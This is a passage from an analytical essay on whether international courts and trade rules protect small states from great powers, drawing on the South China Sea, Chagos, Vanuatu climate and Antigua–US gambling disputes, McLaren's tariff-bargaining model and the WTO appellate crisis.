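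Instead, they asked how much sea each disputed reef or rock could give its owner, whoever that was. Under the Convention, an island that can support human life gives its owner special rights to fish, oil and gas up to 200 nautical miles out. A bare rock gives only 12 nautical miles of territorial sea, and a reef under water at high tide gives nothing. If none of the features was a full island, China's claims to most of the waters near the Philippines would fail even if it owned every rock.

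In July 2016 the tribunal agreed, rejected China's "historic rights" inside the line, and found that China's dredging and island-building had violated its environmental duties. *Small Nations and the Role of International Law* (Hioureas, 2026) describes the ruling as a source of political leverage for the Philippines. Hioureas helped represent the country, so she is not a neutral source on how well the strategy worked.

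China refused to take part in the arbitration that the Philippines brought over the South China Sea, and it rejected the 2016 award. After the new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, set the award aside and asked for Chinese investment, China let Filipino fishermen return to Scarborough Shoal in late 2016. Its coast guard later drove many of them away again. In 2023 and 2024 Chinese vessels fired water cannon at boats supplying a Philippine outpost on another reef. China still occupies the artificial islands it built. The Philippines gained a clear statement of its rights, which other governments cite when they criticize China, but it did not regain control of the waters.

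### Allison's claim

A day before the ruling, the American political scientist Graham Allison predicted that China would defy it. His *Of Course China, Like All Great Powers* (2016) argued that China was following a well-established precedent. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *China ignores international tribunal* (2016) quotes a narrow version of his claim, that no permanent member of the Security Council had ever complied with a ruling of the Permanent Court of Arbitration on the law of the sea. The National Interest's *Can China Really Ignore International Law?* includes a broader version, that none of the five had ever accepted any international court's ruling that in their own view infringed their sovereignty or security.

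Allison's broader claim is hard to test because the great power's own opinion determines which rulings count. If a great power obeys a ruling, Allison could reply that it can't have thought its security was at stake. Stone's theory of informal governance has the same weakness when scholars decide afterward which interests were vital.

The narrower claim can be tested, but in 2016 it rested on very few rulings, some of them recent. A reply published by Rappler pointed out that a separate tribunal decided the Philippines' case and the Permanent Court of Arbitration only provided the registry. It also argued that major powers have sometimes rejected a ruling and later complied with it. Allison wrote too early to see how two of the disputes would develop.

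### Russia pays for a ship

One precedent in Allison's article was a case the Netherlands brought against Russia. In September 2013 Russian forces seized the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Dutch-registered Greenpeace ship, and detained the 30 people on board after activists tried to climb an oil platform. Russia refused to take part in the proceedings. In November the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a standing court in Hamburg, ordered Russia to release the ship and its crew in return for a financial guarantee.

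Russia did not accept the order, but within weeks its parliament passed an amnesty that freed the activists, and in 2014 the authorities released the ship. Arbitrators awarded the Netherlands about €5.4 million in 2017, and in 2019 Russia paid €2.7 million in a settlement with the Dutch government.

Russia did most of what the judges had asked, but it acted late, paid half the sum and did not admit that it was obliged to comply. It had another reason to free the activists, because it was about to host the 2014 Winter Olympics and wanted good publicity. The payment is better evidence that the ruling mattered, since Russia had little other reason to compensate the Netherlands. But a few million euros was trivial for the Russian state, and the Netherlands, a rich country, is small only compared with Russia.

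### Mauritius and the Chagos Islands

The stakes were much higher for Britain in its dispute with Mauritius, an island state of about 1.3 million people. In 1965, as Mauritius approached independence, Britain separated the Chagos Archipelago from it. Between 1967 and 1973, Britain expelled the inhabitants to make way for a British-American military base on Diego Garcia, the largest island. Mauritius could not sue for the islands at the ICJ, because Britain's acceptance of the court's jurisdiction excludes disputes with current and former members of the Commonwealth.

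Mauritius looked for questions related to its claim to the Chagos Islands that a court could answer. In 2010 it challenged a marine reserve that Britain had declared around the islands. In 2015 a law-of-the-sea tribunal found the reserve unlawful, but it could not decide who owned the islands. In 2017 Mauritius persuaded the UN General Assembly to ask the ICJ whether the country's decolonization had been lawfully completed.

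In February 2019, the International Court of Justice found that the decolonization of Mauritius had not been lawfully completed and that Britain must end its administration of the Chagos Islands as rapidly as possible. Joan Donoghue, an American judge, dissented because she thought the opinion got around Britain's refusal to let the Court settle the dispute. Her objection is serious, since consent means less if a state can get the UN General Assembly to ask the Court about its dispute. But the Assembly had dealt with decolonization for decades, so it had its own reason to ask.

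In May 2019 the UN General Assembly voted 116 to 6 to demand that Britain withdraw from the Chagos Archipelago within six months. Britain replied that the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion was not binding, and did not withdraw.

Mauritius next asked a chamber of the Hamburg tribunal to draw its sea boundary with the Maldives. The two countries are too far apart to share a sea boundary unless the Chagos Islands belong to Mauritius. Hioureas, who also worked on this campaign, explains that the case was a way to get a second court to recognize Mauritian sovereignty over the islands. The chamber did so in 2021, holding that findings in advisory opinions "carry no less weight and authority than those in judgments". Its decision relied on a non-binding advisory opinion but was itself binding on the Maldives. Britain was not a party to the case.

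E-International Relations' *Chagos Deal Is Done* (2025) describes the British government's fear that another ruling might make the base harder to run. The base's satellite communications could lose access to radio frequencies that Britain uses on UN authority, contractors might refuse to travel there for fear of being sued, and flights could face challenges under aviation rules. The government was defending an expensive agreement against its critics, so it had a motive to exaggerate these dangers. Still, they show how a ruling could hurt a great power without anyone enforcing it, as long as companies, officials and other judges act as if it were correct.

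On 22 May 2025, Britain and Mauritius signed a treaty recognizing Mauritian sovereignty over the Chagos Archipelago. Britain gave up its legal title but kept what it valued most, the use of Diego Garcia, for 99 years in return for about £101 million a year. Complying would therefore be a much smaller sacrifice than closing the base. The islanders may resettle on the other islands but not on Diego Garcia.

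The treaty has not taken effect. The American secretary of state welcomed it when the two sides signed, according to TRT World's *Completing decolonisation*, but the United States later withdrew its support. *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?*, an analysis on allAfrica, links the change to quarrels with Britain over Greenland and Britain's refusal to let the United States use the island for offensive operations against Iran. The British parliament did not pass the necessary law, and on 23 September 2026 the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, acknowledged that the agreement could not go ahead without American backing.

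The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, met his Mauritian counterpart, Navin Ramgoolam, on 4 November. The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026) reports that they agreed only to work on a shared plan by the end of the year. On 27 November the Mauritian foreign minister said that if this failed, his government would "have to decide on another course of action", according to Asianet Newsable's *Mauritius Sets December Deadline for Chagos Archipelago Agreement Deal* (2026).

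The allAfrica analysis argues that Mauritius gave up its leverage by promising that the base could stay. The promise did leave Mauritius with nothing more to offer the United States. But Britain would almost certainly not have signed without that promise, and a Mauritian threat to close the base would have been hard to believe. The more basic problem is that a small state can win a case against one great power and still have the result depend on another that was never a party to the case.

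Chagos is only a partial exception to Allison's claim. Britain agreed to give up territory that it regarded as its own and that housed an important base, after at first rejecting the rulings against it. But it took six years after the opinion to sign the agreement, and a year and a half later it still governed the islands.

### Vanuatu and the large emitters

Vanuatu, a Pacific state of about 300,000 people, used the advisory procedure to seek a ruling on the conduct of all large greenhouse gas emitters together. Rising seas threaten the country, which produces almost none of the emissions. It led the campaign for a request to the ICJ, and the General Assembly adopted the request by consensus in 2023.

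In July 2025 the Court advised that states have a legal duty to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, and that a state which fails in this duty may owe reparations to those it harms. It also said that governments must count the emissions from burning extracted fuel when they assess a project's environmental effects. This matters to oil producers because most of the emissions from oil occur after they sell it.

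Governments have resisted using the opinion in negotiations. At the UN climate talks in Belém later that year, Saudi Arabia called any mention of it in the final texts a "red, red line" (The Indian Express, *US, Russia vote against climate resolution on greenhouse emissions at UN*). Vanuatu then went back to the General Assembly. Its first draft resolution, in February 2026, demanded full compensation for climate damage, according to the headline of PINA's report (2026).

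The United States urged other countries to press Vanuatu to withdraw the resolution, but Vanuatu refused. On 20 May 2026, after debate over several amendments, the Assembly endorsed the Court's opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. Russia and Saudi Arabia joined the United States in voting against. India abstained, while Britain, France and Germany voted in favour. *Historic UN vote backs World Court climate ruling* (The Nation, Thailand) reports that the American delegate complained of "inappropriate political demands" about fossil fuels. Some abstaining states worried that legal duties set by judges would upset the bargain they had negotiated in the Paris Agreement.

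National and regional courts have been more receptive to the ICJ's opinion. Down To Earth's *US opposes, India and 27 nations abstain* quotes Natalie Jones of the International Institute for Sustainable Development, who counted at least two judgments within six months that reflected the opinion, particularly on emissions from burning extracted fuel. That is a small number, and some courts had reached similar conclusions before the ICJ.

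The Policy Center for the New South's *Law as Provocation* (2026) takes the realist view that the opinion cannot compel states to comply. This is true of the United States, which has left the Paris Agreement and is promoting fossil fuels. Vanuatu's strategy is closer to what Keohane called collective dogma creation. So far there is more evidence that this strategy has changed the accepted standard than that it has changed any great power's behaviour.

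### How often do states comply?

Researchers who count all of the Court's cases find much more compliance than these disputes suggest. The table combines three counts. *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues* covers the ICJ and its predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice. Colter Paulson's 2004 paper, *Compliance With Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice Since 1987*, covers final judgments, and Matei Alexianu's 2023 study covers provisional measures. The figures for these last two come from Garay and colleagues.

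| Count | Decisions covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions* | 29 decisions on territory, rivers and the sea | 25 carried out (86%), 3 carried out after an appeal (10%), 1 not carried out (3%) |
| Paulson, earlier period | ICJ decisions, 1946–1987 | Full compliance with 80% |
| Paulson, later period | ICJ decisions, 1987–2004 | Full compliance with 60% |
| Alexianu | Provisional measures | Compliance with about 50%, and falling in recent years |

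The results differ partly because they rest on different definitions of compliance. The first count includes any decision the parties eventually carried out, while Paulson's figures include only full compliance and so leave out a state that carried out most of a judgment. He also notes that compliance is hard to establish, because governments may say they have complied when they have not, and some effects appear only years later.

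Llamzon studied final judgments after the Nicaragua case and concluded that almost all had achieved "substantial, albeit imperfect, compliance". It made little difference whether the losing state had agreed to the particular case or had only given general consent years before. This is encouraging for small states, which often have to sue an unwilling opponent. But he looked for problems in the cases where the winner alleged non-compliance, and a weak winner may not complain if it needs the loser's goodwill.

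Weaker states defy the Court too. Constanze Schulte's 2004 study found four judgments that states had openly disregarded. The United States lost one of them, the Nicaragua case. In the other three, Albania and Iceland defied judgments that Britain had won, and Iran defied one that the United States had won. Keohane uses Iceland as an example of a state too weak to affect the international system, yet it ignored a ruling on fishing limits that favoured a permanent member of the Security Council. Without enforcement, a judgment does little to constrain any state that cares enough about the issue.

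None of these rates is specific to small states that beat great powers, and there are too few such cases to calculate a meaningful one. Selection also biases the rates, because states try to keep disputes out of court if they expect to lose or could not bear to lose. *Facing a Blow to Sovereignty Why Comply* (2018) reports a similar criticism by the legal scholar Yuval Shany, that a simple compliance rate may mislead if states bring only disputes that are easy to resolve.

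Suppose a great power has 100 disputes with weaker states and would lose all of them in court. In 80, little is at stake, and it would obey 90% of the rulings. The other 20 concern vital interests, and there it would obey only 10%. If every dispute went to court, it would obey 74 of the 100 rulings (72 + 2). If it kept the 20 vital disputes out of court, its compliance rate would rise to 90%, and it would look more law-abiding only because the court never heard the cases in which it was most likely to disobey.

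If small states found a way to bring half of the vital disputes to court, the compliance rate would fall from 90% to 81% (73 out of 90), even though the great power would be just as willing to obey as before. Harder cases may therefore partly explain the decline that Paulson found and the poor recent record on provisional measures.

Russia refused to obey when the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ordered it to suspend its military operations in Ukraine in 2022. Ukraine had brought the case under the Genocide Convention two days after the invasion, arguing that Russia had justified the war with false allegations of genocide. The Convention sends disputes to the ICJ, which now lets any party to the treaty sue another over genocide, even if the violence did not affect it directly. The Gambia used this right against Myanmar in 2019. But when Sudan accused the United Arab Emirates of arming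 a militia, the Court found that it had no jurisdiction because the Emirates had opted out of the treaty's clause on disputes, as CIVICUS Lens' *International Court of Justice offers hope of rules-based order* explains.

Garay and colleagues propose exposing states that defy the ICJ to more penalties. They argue that a state owes its duty to obey the court to every other state as well as to the winner, so all of them may take countermeasures, meaning penalties that would otherwise be unlawful. This would remove one legal obstacle, but the problem of collective action would remain.

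### Rulings that work inside a country

A great power's government may find it harder to ignore its own courts than an international court. Keohane, Moravcsik and Slaughter (2000), in *Legalized Dispute Resolution*, distinguish courts that governments control closely from courts that private people can use and influence. They compare courts by how free the judges are from the governments that appoint them (independence), who can bring a case (access), and how far a ruling takes effect within a country without any further decision by its government (embeddedness).

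The ICJ's judges are fairly independent, as the Chagos opinion suggests, but the Court does poorly on access and embeddedness. Only states can be parties to its cases, so the Chagos islanders could not bring one, and Mauritius and Britain negotiated over their home without making them a party to the treaty. One islander, Bertrice Pompe, did have access to the High Court in London, where she obtained an injunction that delayed the treaty's signing for a few hours until another judge lifted it. Her case shows that a domestic court can halt government action immediately, whereas no international court had ever stopped the British government from acting on Chagos for even a day.

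A ruling that is not embedded in domestic law can fail even when a great power's leader wants to comply. In 2004 Mexico won a case against the United States over Mexican prisoners on death row whom police had not told of their right to contact their consulate. The International Court of Justice held that American courts must review the convictions. President George W. Bush told the state courts to do so, but Texas refused, and in 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that American courts could not enforce the judgment unless Congress passed a law. Congress had not done so when Texas executed José Medellín, one of the prisoners, that August.

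The European Union's Court of Justice is far more embedded in national legal systems. National judges apply EU law themselves and can ask the court how to interpret it. A German company can rely on an EU ruling against the German government in a German court. To defy the ruling, the government would have to disobey its own judges, which is much more politically damaging than ignoring a foreign court. People who would benefit from a ruling also have a reason to bring the case, so a small member state does not have to find the money and courage to do it alone.

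The three dimensions help explain why the climate opinion has had more effect on judges than on diplomats. They explain Chagos less well, since the ICJ's opinion was not embedded in British law, and the pressure came from another international court and from the people and organizations the base relied on. A small state may therefore have a second way to make a ruling hard to ignore, if the great power needs the cooperation of outsiders who take the law seriously.

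A great power also largely chooses for itself whether its own courts will enforce international rulings. Germany gave EU law its force in German courts as part of a much larger bargain with its neighbours. The United States could have given ICJ judgments similar force by statute. In China and Russia, where judges rarely rule against the government on matters it considers important, a small state would gain little even if the law formally required courts to enforce such rulings.

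## Do trade rules protect small economies from large ones?

Small states tend to depend heavily on foreign trade, so a large neighbour's tariffs, or taxes on imports, can do them great damage. In 1947, 23 countries signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), promising to keep tariffs on listed goods below agreed ceilings. In 1995 the members founded the World Trade Organization (WTO), which took over these promises, extended them to services and intellectual property, and set up a stronger procedure for disputes. Unlike the International Court of Justice, the WTO can give a state that wins a dispute permission to retaliate.

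### Who gains from a tariff?

A large country can use a tariff to make foreigners sell to it more cheaply. Suppose a country grows no coffee, imports 100 million kilos a year at $10 a kilo, and then adds a tariff of $2 a kilo. Its shops raise the price to $11, and people buy only 90 million kilos. The country is such a big customer that growers abroad can't sell the rest elsewhere at the old price, so they accept $9.

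The government collects $180 million. Coffee drinkers lose about $95 million, $90 million from paying higher prices and the rest from drinking less coffee. The country as a whole gains $85 million, and the growers lose $95 million.

A small country that imports 1 million kilos can't make growers lower their price. They will sell their coffee elsewhere rather than take less than $10 a kilo, so the price in the country's shops rises by the full $2 tax, to $12. If people then buy 0.8 million kilos, the government collects $1.6 million, all of it from the country's own coffee drinkers, who lose $1.8 million.

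McLaren (1994), in *Size, Sunk Costs, and Judge Bowker's Objection to Free Trade*, shows that a very small country's best tariff is zero because it cannot change its terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports. A large country's best tariff doesn't shrink in the same way when its partner is tiny, although the money it makes from the tariff does. Large countries therefore "have an incentive to pick on tiny countries", which cannot usefully retaliate with tariffs of their own.

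### Reciprocity and most-favoured-nation treatment

Bagwell, Bown and Staiger (2016), in *Is the WTO Passé?*, describe the terms-of-trade theory as the oldest and most established account of why governments sign trade agreements. Each large country would like to push down the prices it pays, but if they all try, they all lose trade. In *Reciprocal Trade Liberalization*, Bagwell and Staiger argue that domestic politics can't explain why governments need a reciprocal agreement to get the tariffs they want, although it affects which tariffs those are. They see the central purpose of such an agreement as removing the tariffs that countries set to shift prices.

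The GATT relies on two rules to protect small economies from large ones. Most-favoured-nation treatment means, as Bagwell and Staiger put it, that each member must offer every other member access to its markets on non-discriminatory terms. If the United States cuts its tariff on shirts in a deal with Japan, it has to cut it for Sri Lanka too. Reciprocity means that members exchange concessions of roughly equal value. In their theory, it means more strictly that each country's imports grow by as much as its exports.

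This stricter kind of reciprocity removes the advantage of size. When a large country lowers its tariffs and buys $50 million more from a small one, and the small one does the same in return, the increases in demand match and relative prices don't change. The GATT applies a similar standard when a member wants to take back a concession, by letting its partners withdraw concessions of equal value. A large country that follows these rules can't expect a higher tariff to make its imports cheaper, so it has no more reason to impose one than the small coffee importer does.

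Reciprocity between two countries could still harm a third if they gave each other special rates, because their deal would change the price the third country gets. Bagwell and Staiger (1997), in *An Economic Theory of GATT*, therefore conclude that reciprocity leads to efficient agreements only if countries also follow the most-favoured-nation rule. They also find that preferential agreements, in which some members give one another better terms than they give outsiders, undermine the system unless the partners are sufficiently similar and form a customs union. The GATT allows preferential agreements much more freely than that.

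Staiger (2021), in *A World Trading System for the Twenty-First Century*, still finds that the terms-of-trade theory compellingly explains what the GATT achieved. But the theory describes what the rules can do when governments obey them. The standard of equal value also protects a small country less than it seems to, because trade worth $50 million may be a tenth of that country's exports but too little for a large country to notice. The small country also has few concessions to offer. It benefits from other members' bargains through the most-favoured-nation rule, but those members choose which goods to bargain over and may leave out the ones it exports.

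### Consensus and market size

On paper, small members can block trade rules that would hurt them, because the GATT and the WTO have normally taken decisions by consensus. A proposal passes only if no member present formally objects. Richard Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2003) distinguishes two kinds of bargaining under this rule. In law-based bargaining, members rely on their procedural rights, and everyone ends up somewhat better off. In power-based bargaining, members also use means from outside the rules, such as access to a large market. The resulting agreements are lopsided and can leave some members worse off than before, even though none formally objected.

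Steinberg found that members began trade rounds, which are long negotiations, with law-based bargaining but finished them with power-based bargaining, when the binding rules took shape. His clearest case is the end of the Uruguay Round in 1994. The United States and the European Community joined the new WTO and withdrew from the old GATT, which ended their most-favoured-nation obligations to any country that stayed behind. A small country could refuse the WTO agreements, but it would lose its guaranteed access to the two largest markets in the world. This is an example of what Gruber calls go-it-alone power. A veto could not protect small countries from it, because the large members did not need the others' consent to leave.

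One agreement countries had to accept in this way covered intellectual property, such as patents and copyrights. Many developing countries had resisted it because they own little intellectual property and mostly buy it from rich countries.

Steinberg's evidence covers how members write the rules. It does not show whether the rules restrain a large country afterwards, and even a lopsided agreement might do so. But it weakens the argument from reciprocity, because the final bargain in a round was not simply an exchange of concessions of equal value.

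### Judge Bowker's objection

A small country can also lose bargaining power by preparing for free trade before it has settled the terms. In 1988, when Canadians were debating a free-trade agreement with the United States, a retired judge named Marjorie Bowker drew public attention with a pamphlet against it. She pointed out that either country could cancel the agreement on six months' notice. Once Canadian companies had rebuilt their factories to serve American customers, she wrote, the United States could threaten to cancel unless Canada gave way on something else.

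Economists mostly favoured the agreement, but McLaren built a model to see when Bowker would be right. It has a small country, a much larger one and two goods, *x* and *y*. A worker in the small country can make 4 units of *x* or 1 of *y*, while a worker in the large country can make 1 unit of either. People want both goods, and each person's welfare is 2√(*xy*), where *x* and *y* are the amounts they consume. Workers choose their industry before the two governments negotiate, and can't change it later.

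Without trade, the small country puts half its workers in each industry. Each person consumes 2 units of *x* and 0.5 of *y*, and welfare is 2√(2 × 0.5) = 2. Under free trade, one unit of *x* buys one unit of *y* on the large country's market. Everyone in the small country makes *x* and sells half of it, so each person has 2 units of each good and welfare is 2√(2 × 2) = 4. This is the usual argument that small countries have the most to gain from trade.

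But if workers expect free trade, they all go into *x* before the talks start, and the small country produces no *y*. If the talks fail, the large country can impose an enormous tariff. People in the small country still export half of their *x*, because they want at least a little *y*, but they get almost nothing for it. Their welfare falls nearly to zero, and the large country gains about 2 units for each of the small country's workers.

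The large country will therefore not accept free trade for less than 2 units per worker. Free trade is worth 4 to the small country, which leaves 2 to divide. McLaren assumes that they split this equally, so the large country receives 3 altogether and the small country keeps 1, half of what it would have had without any trade.

| What people in the small country expect | Share of workers making *x* | Welfare |
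|---|---|---|
| No trade | 50% | 2 |
| A trade war | 80% | 2 |
| Talks leading to free trade | 100% | 1 |
| Free trade with nothing to pay for it | 100% | 4 |

Expecting a trade war is safer in this example because it keeps some workers in *y*. The country can then do without imports more easily, so the large country's best tariff is lower. No individual worker has a reason to stay in *y* for lower pay, because one person's choice hardly affects the country's bargaining position. Everyone moves into the industry that pays best, and their combined choices leave their government in a weaker position to bargain.

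The payment could be money or, McLaren suggests, a concession in any other dispute between the two countries, such as acid rain or the price of energy. In the model, people who complain that free trade will take away their country's sovereignty are referring to such concessions.

If a worker in the small country could make more than 16 units of *x* instead of 4, the ordinary gains from trade would outweigh the lost bargaining power. Talks are also less dangerous for the small country when people can easily do without the imported good, but it may lose everything when they can't. McLaren wondered whether this was why the agreement caused more alarm in Canada, whose economy resembled the American one, than a similar plan was causing in Mexico.

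The model leaves out some of a small country's defences. The small country can't sell to a third country. Production and trade happen only once, so the large country never has to worry about its reputation. McLaren thought selling to several countries would probably help, especially if the most-favoured-nation rule bound them, but he called this speculation. He also found that subsidies for the industry that competes with imports could preserve some of the small country's bargaining power.

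The right to leave the IMF protected its weak members because the Fund needed them. In Bowker's case, a similar right favours the stronger side because the small country has spent money on the assumption that the agreement will last. The small country needs trade law to provide a promise that the large country can't easily take back.

### Antigua sues the United States

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state of roughly 100,000 people, depends on tourism. To diversify its economy, it licensed companies that took online bets, many from Americans. The United States prosecuted foreign-based gambling companies, and in 2003 Antigua complained to the WTO.

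Antigua relied on the WTO's agreement on services, under which each member lists the services it will open to foreigners. The American list included "other recreational services", and Antigua argued that these covered gambling. The dispute then went through every stage the WTO offers. The dates up to 2007 come from the US Trade Representative's record of the case, *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*.

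| Date | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2003 | Antigua asks for consultations | No settlement |
| November 2004 | Panel of experts reports | Antigua wins |
| April 2005 | Appellate Body rules on the appeal | Antigua wins on narrower grounds |
| April 2006 | Deadline for the United States to comply | The United States misses it |
| March 2007 | A second panel checks compliance | The United States has not complied |
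| December 2007 | Arbitrators set a limit on retaliation | $21 million a year |
| January 2013 | WTO members authorize retaliation | Antigua may suspend intellectual-property rights |

The Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, agreed that the United States had promised to open its gambling market. It also accepted that a country may ban remote gambling to protect public morals. The American defence failed because a federal law appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races, and the United States had not shown that its bans applied to domestic and foreign companies alike.

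The United States could therefore have complied by also banning remote bets on horse races at home. Antigua's companies would have gained nothing from such a ban, but the United States told the arbitrators that it would satisfy the ruling. ASIL's *The WTO Gambling Dispute* explains that Washington instead began to withdraw its promise on gambling altogether after the second panel's report. The services agreement allows this if the member negotiates compensation with the members affected. The United States reached terms with the European Union, Japan and Canada in December 2007, but not with Antigua.

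*The Antigua-United States Online Gambling Dispute* (Wohl, 2009), an article in the US trade commission's journal, treats the case as an example of how a promise of market access can have consequences that a government neither expected nor wanted. The United States has said it never meant its promise to include gambling. Antigua called that argument "disingenuous", according to IP-Watch's *WTO* (2013).

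### Retaliation that hurts the right country

WTO law allows retaliation as a way to induce compliance, but limits it to the value of the trade that the winning country has lost. Antigua, which had won a case against the United States over remote gambling, claimed $3.443 billion a year. In the WTO's *United States* (2007), the arbitrators set the figure at $21 million, about 0.6% of the claim. Antigua had assumed that the United States would comply by opening all remote gambling to Antiguan companies, while a majority of the arbitrators assumed that it would open only betting on horse races.

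Normally a country that wins a dispute retaliates in the same sector as the violation. If that isn't practicable or effective, it may retaliate in other sectors under the same agreement. It may turn to a different agreement only if those sectors won't work either and the circumstances are serious enough. The United States argued that Antigua could retaliate in services because Antigua bought about $100 million in services a year from American companies, far more than it needed for $21 million in retaliation.

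The arbitrators accepted that Antigua could restrict American service suppliers but thought that doing so might well not be effective. Antigua's largest service imports were transport, travel and insurance. Restrictions on these would have raised prices for Antiguans and might have harmed tourism, with little effect on the United States. The same was true of telecommunications, where total imports were only about $5 million. The arbitrators did not consider a tariff on American goods, but the coffee example applies there too.

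Antigua therefore asked to suspend its obligations on copyrights, trademarks, industrial designs, patents and trade secrets, and the arbitrators agreed. In principle, this form of retaliation is much more effective for a small state. Antigua could, for example, license a website to sell American films without paying the studios. Its own people would pay less for films, and the loss would fall on companies with influence in Washington. Many developing countries had resisted the intellectual-property agreement, but it gave Antigua obligations it could suspend in retaliation.

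This form of retaliation is also hard to use. The United States warned that suspension would encourage "rampant and uncontrolled" piracy. It is hard to tell when a website has done $21 million of damage, and the arbitrators regretted that Antigua had not explained how it would stay within that limit. IP-Watch's *Bark But No Bite* (2014) reports that Antigua had still not retaliated a year and a half after getting permission. Antigua depends on American tourists and may have feared how Washington would respond.

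In December 2023 the United States told the WTO that it was ready to work towards a settlement with Antigua if the effort was genuine (Antigua News, 2023). St Vincent and the Grenadines, speaking for the African, Caribbean and Pacific members, replied that the largest economy's failure to comply in a dispute with one of the smallest members undermined the whole system. China, India and several others also urged a settlement. By January 2025 the Antiguan government thought a settlement might take "another generation" (Jamaica Observer, *Antigua believes another generation will be needed to settle WTO dispute*, 2025).

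The prime minister's chief of staff, Lionel Hurst, went further and said Antigua would never receive compensation. Caribbean Life's *Antigua says the US will never repay it*, which quotes him, wrongly describes the ruling as an order to pay $21 million a year. The WTO only allowed Antigua to do up to that much damage to the United States each year. Even if Antigua had imposed the full amount, it would have been a tiny penalty for the United States. In terms of the compliance condition described earlier, the United States' outside option was almost as good as keeping the rule.

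### Do small members bring fewer cases?

Antigua is an extreme example, and most disputes never reach retaliation. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, Busch and Reinhardt summarize more than 600 GATT and WTO disputes between 1948 and 1999 and analyse them as settlement negotiations in an institution that cannot enforce its rulings. Antigua and the United States also tried to settle, and asked the panel to stop work for more than four months in 2004 while they talked.

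In later work, the same two scholars found that the stronger procedure introduced in 1995 had improved results for rich complainants more than for poor ones. This counts against a common view that the WTO's firmer legal rules help weak countries most. A poor country often lacks the lawyers to press a case early, when a settlement is most likely, and the other side knows that the poor country can do little to enforce the ruling if it wins.

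The number of complaints is a poor measure of small economies' disadvantage, because a case costs about the same to bring whatever the size of the loss. Suppose a case costs $500,000 and an unlawful barrier cuts every exporter's sales by 2%. A country that sells $1 billion of the product loses $20 million a year and will probably sue. A country that sells $10 million loses $200,000 a year and may well not, although the barrier is just as unlawful and the loss may matter more to its people. Small members would therefore bring fewer cases even if the judges were fair.

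The Advisory Centre on WTO Law, an independent body in Geneva, has given poorer countries cheap legal help since 2001. But a country with a small market still has little to retaliate with, even if it wins its case.

### A court of appeal without judges

Under the GATT, a country that lost a case could stop the other members from adopting the ruling. The WTO reversed this rule, so members adopt a ruling automatically unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. To make up for the lost veto, governments created the Appellate Body, with seven members, three of whom hear each case.

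Filling vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body requires consensus. The United States, which complained that the judges were exceeding their powers, blocked new appointments, and in December 2019 the body no longer had enough members to hear appeals. It has had none since late 2020. On 25 September 2026, the United States blocked the selection process for the 100th time, according to *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* (McLoone, 2026).

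WTO panels still hear cases, but a losing country can now appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal, and governments can't adopt the panel's ruling while the appeal is pending. The loser has in effect regained the veto it had under GATT. If Antigua had brought its complaint under these conditions, the American appeal of January 2005 would have stopped the case, and Antigua would not even have received permission to retaliate.

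In 2020 the European Union, China, Canada and other World Trade Organization members set up a substitute for its Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Participants promise to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators and to accept the result. Iceland and Singapore belong to it, so it gives some small economies a working appeals process in disputes with the European Union and China. It doesn't help them against the United States, which has not joined.

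Large countries also have trouble enforcing panel rulings against the United States. Early in 2026 a WTO panel upheld a Chinese complaint about American tax credits that favour domestically made parts for solar and wind projects, and recommended that the United States withdraw the subsidies by 1 October. The American trade office called part of the panel's reasoning "absurd", according to PV Tech's *US defends IRA domestic content bonus after China scores WTO win*.

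### The tariffs of 2025 and 2026

On 2 April 2025 President Donald Trump announced new tariffs on imports from almost every country. The tariffs, which the White House called "reciprocal", had little to do with reciprocity in the GATT's sense. Officials calculated each country's rate by dividing the American trade deficit with that country by the value of American imports from it and halving the result, with a minimum of 10%. Rates therefore differed by country, contrary to the most-favoured-nation rule, and many exceeded the ceilings that the United States had promised to respect.

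The highest rate, 50%, fell on Lesotho, a poor country of about 2.3 million people in southern Africa. Lesotho sells clothes and diamonds to the United States and buys very little from it, so the US trade deficit with Lesotho was about 99% of the value of US imports from there. Many of Lesotho's garment factories opened to serve the American market after a 2000 US law let in African goods duty-free. They are the kind of investment Bowker warned about, since a factory that makes jeans for American brands can't quickly find other customers.

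Lesotho asked for talks instead of retaliating, and its US tariff rate came down to 15% in August 2025. Switzerland, small but rich, faced a rate of 39% that month. It also negotiated, and in November it secured a rate of 15% after its companies promised to invest $200 billion in the United States. Such concessions resemble those in McLaren's model, in which the small country gives up something of value to keep its access to the market. Each government also had a reason to settle before its competitors did, which made it unlikely that small exporters would act together.

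The complaints that reached the WTO in 2025 came from larger economies: Canada, China and Brazil. The most effective legal challenge came from American importers, including a family-owned toy company, who sued their own government. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law Trump had used to impose the tariffs did not authorize any. As with the European Union's court, private parties with money at stake brought the case before judges whom the government could not easily ignore. But the judges were interpreting an American statute, not WTO law, and Trump quickly imposed new tariffs under a different statute.

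Brazil asked the WTO for a panel on American tariffs on Brazilian goods. The United States blocked the request on 24 November 2026, saying that the tariffs addressed long-standing concerns (McLoone 2026, *US Blocks WTO Review Of Sweeping Tariffs On Brazil*). A country can normally block only the first request for a panel. Antigua's first request also failed, in June 2003, but it got its panel when it asked again a month later. Brazil can ask again too, but if it wins, the United States can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

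## What is left when a great power withdraws or uses force?

The United States disabled the World Trade Organization's court of appeal while remaining a member. A great power that dislikes a rule can also withdraw from the treaty, break the rule openly, or take the subject to another body where weaker states have less say. Each choice leaves small states with different rights and allies.

### Leaving, breaking and moving elsewhere

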